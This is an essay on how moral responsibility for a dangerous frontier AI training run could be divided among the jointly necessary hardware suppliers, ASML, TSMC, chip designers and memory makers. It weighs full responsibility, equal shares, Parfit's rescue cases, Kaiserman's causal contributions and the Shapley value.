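# Dividing moral responsibility among the jointly necessary suppliers of AI hardware

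## Four necessary hardware inputs and how responsibility could be divided

Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that sits beside the chips. Suppose that a training run wrongly exposes people to a risk of catastrophe, and that the run would have been impossible if any one of ASML, TSMC, the chip's designer and the memory maker had withheld its contribution. How responsible is each of the four?

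Each supplier seems responsible for the whole run because any one of them could have stopped it, but it is equally plausible that each is responsible for only a part, since none could have brought it about alone.

The question is conditional, so people who think frontier training is harmless or worth its risks can still consider it. Some people think the danger is grave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against building AI that far surpasses humans, and its plan for monitoring compliance relies on the chip supply chain being narrow. Many others, inside and outside the industry, think the danger is small, remote or manageable.

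Hardly anyone has asked how to divide moral responsibility among these suppliers. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) notes how little AI ethics research deals with semiconductor supply chains, and it covers fairness, sustainability and access rather than catastrophe. Philosophers and lawyers have well-developed theories of shared responsibility, but they devised them for cases involving assassins, polluters and careless drivers, and have rarely applied them to chip suppliers.

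### From lithography machine to finished module

An accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations of AI. Nvidia's Rubin will do as an example.

Its history begins in an ASML factory, years before anyone trains a model on it. ASML's lithography machines shine light through a patterned plate, called a mask, and shrink the image onto a silicon disk, the wafer, which carries a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature such a machine can print follows from a formula in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025:

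smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ stands for refinements of the process. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the best older deep-ultraviolet machines. To produce EUV light, ASML's machines shoot droplets of molten tin at 70 meters per second, flatten each droplet with a laser pulse, and then hit it with a stronger pulse that turns it into a light-emitting plasma. This happens 50,000 times a second. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Without them, a chipmaker must build up the finest layers through repeated exposures on older equipment, which takes more masks and steps and yields fewer working chips. Frontier training could not then continue at its present scale.

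The designer creates the pattern that the machine prints. Nvidia's engineers arranged Rubin's 336 billion transistors into 224 processing blocks on two dies, which are single pieces of patterned silicon. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the engineers also had to devise a link fast enough to make the two work as one chip. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. A factory can't make chips without a design, and ordinary processors are too slow and expensive to replace accelerators in training.

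Nvidia sends the design to TSMC. For each layer of the chip, TSMC deposits a film of material on the wafer, adds a light-sensitive coating, exposes and develops the pattern, etches away the excess material and strips off the remaining coating. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a wafer on the 3-nanometer process, which Rubin uses, goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of them with EUV light. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take six months. Leading-edge fabrication is the skill of doing all this with so few errors that enough of the chips work, and chip designers buy that skill from TSMC instead of trying to reproduce it. Without TSMC, the designs would not be manufactured and most of the EUV machines that print accelerators would go unused.

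A memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed close beside the processor to feed it data. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's speed at 35 petaflops, or 35 million billion operations a second, in a four-bit number format, and Nvidia gives the memory's top speed as 22 terabytes a second. At those speeds, the chip can carry out roughly 1,600 operations in the time it takes to read a single byte. Engineers have to work to keep the processor busy even with memory this fast, and with ordinary memory most of the processor would sit idle. Stacking helps because it makes room for a very wide connection. According to SK hynix (2025), each stack of its latest type, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines running at over 10 gigabits a second. That comes to about 2.5 terabytes a second per stack, and Rubin has eight stacks.

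The memory maker ships the stacks to TSMC, which uses its CoWoS packaging process to mount them and the two logic dies on a shared layer of wiring. This completes the module.

The four inputs overlap. TSMC does the packaging as well as the fabrication. Memory makers also use EUV machines, so both the memory and the processor depend on ASML. In April 2026, DIGITIMES reported that SK hynix would use TSMC's processes for the bottom die of its memory stacks, starting with HBM4.

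Training also depends on inputs beyond these four. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists further stages with very few suppliers, including advanced masks, the tools that coat wafers for exposure, and several kinds of deposition equipment. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the chain back to electricity and refined gallium. ASML, TSMC, the designers and the memory makers hold the best-known chokepoints, which are stages that nobody can bypass and that one or very few firms supply. But anyone who wants to divide responsibility by the number of contributors will have to explain why only these four are counted.

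### What the inputs are necessary for

Lawyers and philosophers commonly judge necessity by the but-for test: an act is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would have failed to occur without it. The case of the four suppliers is easy to write down. Let each input count as 1 if its supplier provides it and 0 if not. Then

run = lithography × fabrication × design × memory

and a single zero makes the product zero. Contributors who stand in this relation are jointly necessary. Each passes the but-for test, and passes it for the whole run, since taking away any one of them takes away everything. Add up those four losses and they come to four runs, when there was only one. So the test can establish that a supplier was necessary, but it gives no way of dividing the outcome among them.

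It also gives different answers for different outcomes. The broadest outcome is that any frontier training happens anywhere. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, reported that the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), without Nvidia hardware. It is debatable whether LongCat-2.0 is a frontier model, and Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, found that Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training, though they did well at running finished models. But if LongCat-2.0 is a frontier model, Nvidia was not necessary for frontier training as such. ASML may still have been necessary, because according to Patel, all of China's 7-nanometer production relies on ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines.

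The case for calling each input necessary is much stronger for training at today's scale, which is a more demanding outcome. Patel estimates that filling a gigawatt of data-center capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Making these wafers requires about 2 million EUV exposures, which would occupy three and a half machines for about a year. Those machines cost roughly $1.2 billion and the gigawatt roughly $50 billion, so lacking an input that accounts for a few percent of the cost can delay the whole project. Akimitsu makes the same point about chokepoints in general, arguing that buyers could easily absorb a higher price for such an input but would be badly hurt by losing it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, treats this dependence as an opportunity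 because the small number of plants and suppliers worldwide makes a halt feasible.

A supplier can be necessary for production even when a small cut in its output would make no difference. Production grows only as fast as its slowest link, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and in late 2025 the slowest link was perhaps memory. In a simple model, the number of accelerators equals the smallest number that any one input allows. Cutting the scarcest input by a tenth then means a tenth fewer accelerators, while cutting a plentiful one by a tenth may change nothing, though cutting either to zero ends production.

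Training this year depends on what the suppliers did some time ago. TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the runs that start this month would go ahead even if its plants closed today. ASML's lag is far longer. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026, by Patel's count, and lithography machines last a long time. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold over the past thirty years are still in use. If ASML had stopped selling machines in January but kept servicing the old ones, training in 2026 would have gone on much as it did. But training on this scale would not exist if ASML had never sold an EUV machine.

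A supplier can be called necessary only once both the act and the outcome are specified. For the four suppliers, the outcome is one run at today's scale, and the acts are the sales that equipped it, some of them made years ago. Whether a rival would have filled the gap if one of them had refused to sell is a separate question.

### Responsibility, blame and liability

A power cut can be responsible for spoiled food. That is causal responsibility, and it requires no mind at all. Moral responsibility is a relation between an agent and an outcome. On a common view it takes a causal contribution, control over what one did, and some ability to foresee where it might lead. Control and foresight clearly come in degrees. Philosophers dispute whether causal contribution does, and much of the disagreement over jointly necessary contributors turns on that dispute. (Anyone who doubts that a company can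 be morally responsible may read "TSMC" as short for the people who decide what TSMC sells.)

Someone can be responsible for something bad without being to blame for it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save the patient's life is responsible for the loss of the leg but deserves thanks. Likewise, if the benefits of frontier training justified its risks, the suppliers would share responsibility for those risks without deserving blame. The question is therefore about a training run that is assumed to be wrong.

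Liability is what a wrongdoer owes or what others may impose on it, such as compensation, a fine or a ban on further sales. Compensation is limited to the victim's loss, so someone who loses $100 million can recover at most $100 million, however many people wronged them, and the others need not pay what one wrongdoer has already paid. Moral responsibility may not be limited in this way. Two people might each be fully responsible for the same outcome, meaning that each is as responsible as if they had brought it about alone.

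The developer that runs the training is also responsible, quite possibly more than any supplier. Its free decision comes after the sale of the hardware and leads to the danger, and some would say this relieves the suppliers of all responsibility. Every way of dividing responsibility among the suppliers assumes that they still bear some.

### Harm and risk

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has harmed nobody, but has exposed everyone on the road to a danger they should not have had to face. Frontier training may likewise never lead to catastrophe. There would then be no harm for anyone to be responsible for, but people would still have been exposed to the risk.

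For risk, the but-for test compares probabilities. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the run goes ahead and q the probability if it does not, so that the run adds p − q. When all four inputs are necessary, a supplier that withholds its input removes all of p − q, not a quarter of it. If the run raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 1 percent, each supplier could have prevented the full percentage point. But if other developers are about to carry out runs nearly as dangerous, q is close to p, and a supplier can be necessary for this run while having little effect on the overall risk.

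Responsibility for harm and responsibility for risk also differ in timing. Responsibility for harm can only be settled after the harm occurs, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to settle it. The suppliers decide beforehand, when they have only the risk to go on.

### Four answers

The simplest answer is that ASML, TSMC, the designer and the memory maker are each as responsible for the risk as if they had imposed it alone. A second answer divides a single total equally among the four, on the ground that the run would fail without any one of them, so there is no reason to rank them. A third weights the shares by replaceability, so that a supplier bears more responsibility the less likely it is that someone else would have supplied the same input. A fourth sets necessity aside and divides responsibility by what each supplier knew about the risk, how much power it had to change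 the outcome and how much it gained.

Real suppliers differ in what they know and expect. Patel describes ASML and its lens maker, Zeiss, as planning for far less growth in AI than the AI companies foresee. Such differences would make it harder to compare full responsibility, equal shares and weighting by replaceability, so for those three answers it is best to assume that all four suppliers know equally much about the danger and have the same aim of selling their products. Only the answer based on knowledge, power and benefit does not use this assumption.

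## The case for full responsibility for each contributor

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and that the involvement of others does not make any of them less responsible. He rejected the common view that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among the contributors. On that view, TSMC could point to ASML, the chip designer and the memory maker and accept only a quarter of the responsibility. If Zimmerman is right, each of the four suppliers is as responsible for the risk as a single company would be if it had supplied all the hardware itself.

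The claim is only that the number of other contributors makes no difference to a supplier's responsibility, so the comparison with a single company keeps everything else the same. If TSMC sells wafers for profit and half suspects that they will contribute to a catastrophe, the single company also acts for profit and has the same half suspicion. This doesn't equate TSMC with someone who sets out to cause a catastrophe, and the developer can still be more responsible than a fully responsible supplier.

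### No fixed amount to use up

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) also rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided: "Responsibility is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out." When two people murder a third together, he argues, each may get the sentence that a lone murderer would get. He makes this point while discussing people who talk others into doing wrong. The person persuaded could have refused, and may receive all the punishment the act deserves, but on Nozick's view this does not by itself clear the persuader.

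If responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, the developer's later decision could leave the suppliers with none. The philosopher Blomberg argues that someone can be fully, though not necessarily solely, blameworthy for what another person freely and intentionally does.

But the murder example is limited support for holding each supplier fully responsible. The two murderers cooperate and both want the victim dead, whereas ASML and TSMC want to sell their products. Prison sentences are also a rough guide to responsibility, since courts also consider deterrence and public safety. And the people Nozick considers most likely to remain responsible are those who try to get others to do wrong and succeed, which does not describe a firm that sells a lithography machine. His point removes one argument for letting the suppliers off, but it does not show that each is fully responsible.

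A more direct argument is that the mere presence of other wrongdoers is not an excuse, a point that Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes from Zimmerman. Someone who causes harm is less responsible if they could not have known, or if they had no control over what they did, but not simply because others also did wrong. A burglar might have a choice between a safe that one person can open and a safe that takes two. If partners reduced responsibility, he could halve his own by picking the harder safe and bringing a friend. In the same way, a company that made all the hardware could split into four, and the managers of its lithography division would then be only a quarter as responsible for doing the same work. It is hard to believe that the split would reduce their responsibility.

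### Two rescue missions

Derek Parfit made the best-known argument against dividing an outcome by the number of contributors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he calls this method the share-of-the-total view and lists it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics.

In Derek Parfit's First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. Four people standing on a platform would provide enough weight to raise the lift and save them all. A volunteer could be one of the four, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly, in which case a fifth person would take the volunteer's place. Suppose all five go to the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, each saves a fifth of the miners, or 20 lives, so the volunteer should join because 20 is more than 10. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the volunteer saves no additional miners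 by joining, and the ten other people die. Dividing by four instead leads to the same mistake, because 25 is also more than 10.

In the Second Rescue Mission, only four rescuers are available, and all hundred people die if any of the four stays away. The volunteer, one of the four, could save fifty others by going elsewhere. The share-of-the-total view credits the volunteer with only a quarter of the hundred lives, or 25, so it implies that the volunteer should go elsewhere. Fifty more people would then die than if the volunteer had joined.

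| | With a fifth person ready | Without a fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's equal share for joining | 20 | 25 |
| Lives the volunteer could save elsewhere | 10 | 50 |
| Advice from comparing these two numbers | Join | Go elsewhere |
| Total saved if the volunteer joins | 100 | 100 |
| Total saved if the volunteer goes elsewhere | 110 | 50 |

The four hardware inputs are like the mission without a fifth person, since the run fails if any one of them is missing. The supply chain would be more like the mission with a fifth person if a rival were ready to sell one of these inputs.

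Parfit tries to repair the share-of-the-total view before giving it up. He first suggests that people who join might subtract from their own share whatever they take away from the shares of others. When a fifth person is ready, the volunteer's joining reduces each of the other four shares from 25 to 20. This total loss of 20 cancels the volunteer's own share of 20, so the volunteer should go and save the ten, which is correct. But when nobody is ready to step in, the volunteer still gets only 25 and still goes to the wrong place. So people must also add whatever they contribute to the shares of others. Without the volunteer the other three would have saved nobody, and with the volunteer they have 25 each. Adding their 75 to the volunteer's own 25 makes 100.

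The repaired view now gives the right advice in both missions, but it credits each of the four rescuers with all hundred lives, so it no longer divides anything. There is a simple reason for this. Shares always add up to the total, so a person's own share plus the change in everyone else's share is just the change in the total:

credit = lives saved with this person − lives saved without this person

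The but-for test can be expressed in numbers by subtracting the lives that would be saved without a rescuer from the lives saved with them. The result is 100 − 100 = 0 when someone else is ready to step in and 100 − 0 = 100 when nobody is. Parfit accepts that each rescuer counts as saving a hundred lives, since each does so with the help of the others. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees that dividing by the size of the group adds no moral insight, and advises people to compare the totals.

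The rule seems to give the wrong answer if each of the four rescuers could instead save fifty other people elsewhere. Each would think that joining saves a hundred, so all four would join, when they could have saved two hundred by splitting up. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending Parfit's view, replies that people have to consider what the others would actually do. If the other three would leave when one leaves, leaving saves two hundred, and the rule recommends it.

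This is true, but it doesn't cover every case. If the other three will stay on the platform whatever happens, joining saves a hundred people and leaving saves fifty. Each of the four can then be right to join, even though together they save a hundred fewer people than they could have. Dividing by four would have led to a better result, because each would have compared 25 with 50 and gone elsewhere. Parfit handles such cases by asking people to think about what they could achieve as a group, and to persuade the others if they can. The suppliers should do this too, because if each firm decides what to do by assuming the other three will carry on as before, they may miss something better that they could do together.

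### From lives saved to risks imposed

Parfit counts an act as harming people if they are worse off than they would have been without it, and he measures benefit the same way. His numbers are easy to transfer to chip suppliers. Suppose a training run adds a one in ten thousand chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, which is 100 expected deaths. Suppose also that all four suppliers are necessary, and that TSMC would spend its profit from the sale on saving 50 lives, while the others would do nothing comparable with theirs.

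If TSMC counts only a quarter of the expected deaths, it weighs 25 deaths against 50 lives saved and decides to sell. But its refusal would have prevented all 100 deaths, so the sale leads to 50 more deaths than it prevents. In general, a firm that counts one share out of n will accept harms up to n times as great as the good it does, so the more suppliers a run needs, the more harm each of them will tolerate.

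Now suppose that a rival would make the same wafers if TSMC refused, and that TSMC's profit would save only 10 lives. If TSMC counts a quarter of the expected deaths, it counts 25, which is more than 10, so it refuses. The rival then sells the wafers, the risk stays the same, and TSMC doesn't save the 10 lives. Dividing by four therefore makes a supplier too ready to sell when it is necessary and too ready to refuse when it is easily replaced.

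A supplier also cannot dismiss the risk just because its probability is small. Parfit points out that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, particularly if many components each posed such a chance every day. Companies that repeatedly supply training runs are in a similar position.

These cases show that a supplier deciding what to do should count all of the risk that its refusal would remove. They are a much weaker guide to how much blame it deserves if it decides wrongly. Parfit separates these two questions. He thinks that two gunmen who fire at the same person act wrongly even if either bullet alone would have been fatal, though on his measure neither gunman harms the victim. He also admits to changing the ordinary meaning of "harm," a word people usually reserve for the main or immediate cause.

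A reader of *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* drew the same distinction in a comment, between a rule for assigning credit and a rule for making decisions. Someone can decide as Parfit recommends and still divide a fixed amount of credit afterward. It would be consistent to say that TSMC must count all 100 expected deaths before it sells, and that it deserves only a quarter of the blame if it sells anyway.

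It would also be a little odd, because how much blame people deserve seems to depend on the reasons they ignored, and TSMC ignored a reason worth 100 lives, not 25. This argument is probably the best way to get from Parfit's cases to full blame, but it needs a premise that he does not supply. It also has the awkward result that a firm that knew a rival would step in would deserve hardly any blame, since it ignored hardly any reason of this kind. Anyone who finds that too lenient will want an argument for full responsibility that does not depend on what a refusal would have changed.

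### Another firm's help as one more condition

Zimmerman argues for full responsibility with the example of a gunman, whose shot kills someone only if many other conditions hold. The laws of physics must work as usual, nothing may block the bullet, and the victim must not be wearing a bulletproof vest. Nobody thinks the gunman is less responsible because his shot depended on these conditions. If killing the victim takes two bullets, another person's shot becomes one more condition. Zimmerman sees no reason why this condition should reduce the gunman's responsibility when the others do not.

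Nobody seems to have applied this argument to chip suppliers, but it suits them well. An ASML machine contributes to a training run only if the electricity stays on, somebody refines gallium, no earthquake destroys the factory and TSMC uses the machine. ASML cannot claim to be less responsible because it relied on the electricity, so its reliance on TSMC should not make it less responsible either.

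An example from *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* supports Zimmerman. Suppose someone pays $100 for the delivery of a medicine that saves a life. If the share-of-the-total view divides credit only among people, the payment counts as doing twice as much good when a robot makes the delivery as when a person does. Similarly, if the memory came from an automated plant with no owner, the responsibility of ASML, TSMC and the designer would each rise from a quarter to a third, although none of them had done anything different.

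The philosopher Alex Kaiserman agrees with much of this. He thinks a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about the person, the outcome and the relation between them, so there is no fixed total to divide. It does not even matter whether the second bullet came from a murderer or from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf. But he counts a second shot as a cause, not just one more condition. When people ask who is responsible for a death, they treat some facts as background, such as the laws of physics and the absence of obstacles, and others as causes. On his account, a gunman whose bullet was enough to kill has caused the death, while a gunman whose bullet needed another has only contributed to causing it and is only partly responsible.

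This reply is serious because it shows that someone can reject the pie model and still deny that each supplier is fully responsible. It also greatly weakens the argument from the ownerless memory plant. The memory would be one of the causes whether or not the plant had an owner, so ASML's contribution would be just as partial in either case.

Kaiserman's reply then depends on how to tell a cause from a background condition. He follows the philosopher J. L. Mackie in saying that background facts tend to be normal in at least one of several senses: they are usual, things are working as designed, or they are morally acceptable. These senses conflict for the suppliers. TSMC routinely makes chips, and ASML designs its machines for chipmakers to use, so TSMC's work could count as background to ASML's sale. ASML would then be fully responsible after all, and the same reasoning would apply to the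 other three. But if frontier training is wrong, and TSMC ought not to supply it, then TSMC's work is not morally acceptable and looks more like a cause. The reply defeats Zimmerman's argument only if the moral sense takes priority, and Kaiserman offers no general rule that gives it priority.

The answer also depends on what causing something means. In a comparison by the philosopher Sara Bernstein, which Kiener reports, if causing means passing on energy, then someone whose act was not enough by itself contributed less than a lone cause would have, and is less responsible. If it means making a difference, each necessary contributor makes all the difference. The energy account may work for bullets, but it fits the hardware suppliers badly, because the design of an accelerator passes on practically no energy to a training run that could not happen without it. The difference-making account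 fits them better, and it implies that each of the four suppliers is fully responsible.

Kiener distinguishes partly causing an outcome from causing part of it. If two gunmen's bullets are both needed to kill someone, each gunman partly causes the death, but neither causes part of it, because a death cannot be divided. The same is true of a risk. If a run adds one chance in ten thousand of catastrophe, no separate portion of that chance comes from the lithography, so ASML is responsible for the whole risk. Kaiserman can accept this and still say that ASML is responsible for it to a lesser degree than a lone supplier would be. The claim that each supplier is responsible for the whole risk is therefore easier to defend than the claim that each is fully responsible for it.

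### Totals above 100 percent

If each of the four suppliers is 100 percent responsible, the total is 400 percent. This may seem absurd, since there was only one run.

Here, 100 percent means as much responsibility as a lone supplier would have, so a supplier can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. The total would be absurd only if 100 percent meant all the responsibility there is. People often confuse full and sole responsibility in ordinary speech. When a government says that its enemy bears full responsibility for a war, it usually means that it bears none itself. A memory maker called fully responsible for a dangerous training run might well protest, correctly, that it did not act alone, but being fully responsible does not imply that it did.

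*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a harmless example, in which a debater wins a round because two of the three judges vote for her. She would have lost without her own performance, or if either of those two judges had voted the other way. She and the two judges were therefore each necessary for the whole victory, but nobody concludes that she won three times. Their contributions can't be added together because each comes from a different comparison, in which one person's part changes and everybody else's stays the same. Likewise, if ASML and TSMC had both refused to sell, together they would have prevented only one run.

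Compensation must add up, but that limits what the suppliers would have to pay, not how responsible they are.

Full responsibility does have a practical drawback. If the four suppliers are equally well informed and have the same aims, it gives no reason to approach one of them before another. A government deciding whose sales to restrict first will need another basis for its choice.

### Too many responsible firms

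Others besides the four suppliers pass the but-for test. The makers of the advanced masks and coating tools on Lin's list may pass it, and so may the power companies and gallium refiners at the far end of Akimitsu's supply chain. ASML also depended on the people who taught its engineers optics. If everyone who was necessary is fully responsible, then even those teachers are fully responsible, which is hard to believe.

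But necessity establishes only the causal link. Responsibility also requires control and some ability to foresee the outcome, and blame requires wrongdoing. Someone who taught optics in 1985 could not have foreseen frontier training and did nothing wrong. A refiner that sells gallium to traders and doesn't know where it goes is probably in the same position. A firm is in a different position if it knows its product will be used in a training run that wrongly endangers people and could decline to sell it.

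Sometimes many firms will meet this requirement. The makers of coating tools may know as well as ASML does what chipmakers use their equipment for, and then they too would be fully responsible. Dividing the responsibility has a stranger result, though holding so many firms fully responsible may sound harsh. If investigators found sixteen more firms that were necessary and knew what they were doing, equal division would cut TSMC's share from 25 percent to 5 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about TSMC. Under full responsibility, we can judge TSMC without first identifying every other contributor.

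Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Many other writers on AI ethics fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for the harm an AI system causes because nobody had enough control over it or could foresee what it would do. By responsibility, Kiener means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it affected. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a careful truck driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an answer.

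Kiener's example of joint causation is a self-driving car. Its software speeds up when the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Its owner has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener holds both the software's engineer and the owner answerable for it. He says the same of many of the testers, regulators, interface designers and executives who had a part in such a car. He does not mention chipmakers. They would belong on his list if they have an obligation to guard against the dangers of frontier training, which is the point in dispute.

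Even then, Kiener's argument would not make each supplier fully responsible. A person is either answerable or not, but Kiener allows that joint contributors may be responsible to different degrees, which affects how strong their obligation to answer is. ASML could owe the public an explanation while being less responsible than a company that had supplied everything.

He also thinks that abundance creates a dilemma, because holding very many responsible people to account is impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The practical difficulty is small if only four companies are responsible, because a legislature could question all of them in a week. It grows once the mask makers, tool makers and refiners are included. If the legislature then questioned only ASML, TSMC, the designer and the memory maker because they were the easiest to find, those four could fairly ask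 why it had left the others alone.

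## The case for equal shares

If a legislature questioned the four suppliers, each could reply that it provided one of four necessary inputs and so bears a quarter of the responsibility. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because each firm did less than a lone supplier would have done.

A company that made the lithography machines, the designs and the memory as well as the wafers would do everything TSMC does, plus three more things the run could not do without. If TSMC is just as responsible as this company would be, those three further contributions add nothing to the company's responsibility. It seems more natural that someone who does more toward a wrong is more responsible for it. The burglar who brings a friend to a two-person safe is a problem for this argument, because he too does less than a lone burglar would, yet he seems no less responsible. Anyone who favors equal shares therefore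 has to explain why doing only part of the work should make someone less responsible.

### Contributing to a causing

Kaiserman explains partial responsibility by comparing causation to surrounding a tree. Alice and Bob can surround a wide trunk by joining hands, though neither could do it alone. If Alice's arms are longer, she contributed more to surrounding the tree, because she came closer to doing it by herself, but it makes no sense to say that she surrounded it more than Bob did. Kaiserman thinks that several events can likewise together cause an outcome that none of them causes alone, and that contributing to a causing comes in degrees although causing itself is all or nothing. On this view, ASML and the other three are each only partly responsible because they contribute to a single causing of the training run.

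He measures each contribution by how likely the outcome was, given that one cause:

contribution of i = P(outcome | i) / sum of P(outcome | j) over all the causes j

Here P(outcome | i) is the probability of the outcome given that cause i occurs. Dividing by the sum makes the contributions to any one causing add up to 1.

Kaiserman's examples are committees and car crashes, but his formula is easy to apply to a supply chain. Suppose that each of the four suppliers independently had an even chance of providing its input. If ASML provides the machines, the run goes ahead only if the other three also cooperate, and the probability of that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The probability is the same for each of the other suppliers, so each contributes 1/8 divided by the sum of the four probabilities, 4/8, which is a quarter.

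The shares are equal only because the suppliers were equally likely to cooperate. If ASML, TSMC and the memory maker each had a 90 percent chance of cooperating and the designer only 60 percent, the probability of the run would be 0.729 given the designer's cooperation, but 0.486 given the cooperation of any one of the others. The designer would then contribute a third and each of the others two ninths, so the firm most likely to refuse would contribute the most by supplying. This is a little strange. It also shows that being equally indispensable isn't enough for equal shares on Kaiserman's account. The suppliers must also be alike in their chances of cooperating and in anything else that affects the probabilities.

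Kaiserman can divide causal contributions in this way and still deny that there is a fixed amount of responsibility. The contributions add up to 1, but some may come from events for which nobody is responsible. If three of the four suppliers had no idea what their products were for, the fourth would still be about a quarter responsible, and nobody would be responsible for the rest. Total responsibility can also exceed 100 percent when an outcome has two separate sets of causes, each enough to produce it. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) applies the idea to compensation, arguing that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

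Some philosophers deny that causation comes in degrees. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* challenges the assumption that it does, which underlies a common argument that civilians are not liable to attack in war because they contribute so little to an unjust threat. Kaiserman partly avoids the challenge by agreeing that causing has no degrees and assigning them instead to contributions to a causing. But a critic can still doubt that these contributions have degrees when every contributor is indispensable. Alice's arms are longer than Bob's whether or not they surround a tree, whereas lithography and memory share no such measure. The formula compares them by probability, and it is debatable whether a probability measures how much of the work a firm did.

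Partial responsibility also need not mean partial blame. Kaiserman allows that a gunman who believes his bullet is enough to kill may be as blameworthy as a lone killer, even if it takes a second bullet to kill the victim. The suppliers do not make this mistake, since each knows it needs the others. Still, a firm that is a quarter responsible for a run could deserve more than a quarter of the blame a lone supplier would.

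### The Shapley value

Game theory offers another route to a quarter each. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result by imagining that the contributors join one at a time. Each receives whatever the result gains at the moment of joining, and the rule averages these gains over every possible order. For n contributors,

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

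The sum runs over every group S that does not include i. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what S achieves alone. n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 24, the number of orders in which four suppliers can join.

When all four inputs are necessary, v is 0 for any group that lacks one of them and 1 for the full group. The last supplier to join therefore adds the whole run, and the first three add nothing. Each supplier comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, so its share is 6/24, or a quarter. With n necessary suppliers, supplier i changes v only by joining the group of all the others, which has a weight of (n − 1)! × 0! / n!, or 1/n, in the formula. If the run adds p − q to the probability of catastrophe, each supplier's share of that increase is (p − q)/n.

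This rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to what the full group achieves. Symmetry gives equal shares to two contributors who would add the same amount to every group. The null-player condition gives nothing to someone who never adds anything. Additivity requires a supplier's share of the combined risk from two training runs to equal the sum of its shares of the risk from each. The averaging ensures that shares don't depend on who comes first. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) loosely describes additivity this way, but additivity is a different requirement.

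For four indispensable suppliers, efficiency requires the shares to add up to one run, and symmetry requires them to be equal. These two conditions are enough to give each supplier a quarter without the formula, so the mathematics adds little to the moral argument in this case. Zimmerman would reject efficiency because it assumes a fixed total.

Computer scientists who use the Shapley value to allocate responsibility make limited claims for it. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) chose it because it is familiar and standard, and they avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their account leaves out intentions and values. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) do not aim to formalize moral responsibility, though they hope their method can contribute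 to doing so.

The work of Baier and colleagues helps answer the complaint that averaging over orders of joining ignores each supplier's power to stop the run alone. They hold a group causally responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. Each of the four suppliers could have prevented the run this way. If the suppliers now refuse one at a time, the first refusal prevents the run and later refusals add nothing. Each supplier comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, so each share is again a quarter. A supplier can therefore have the power to veto the whole run and bear only a quarter of the responsibility, provided that the other three have the same power.

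Another formula gives the same result. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees prefer a generalized version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that counts the groups in which a member is decisive. The only group that can equip a run contains all four suppliers, and each is decisive in it, so a normalized count gives each a quarter.

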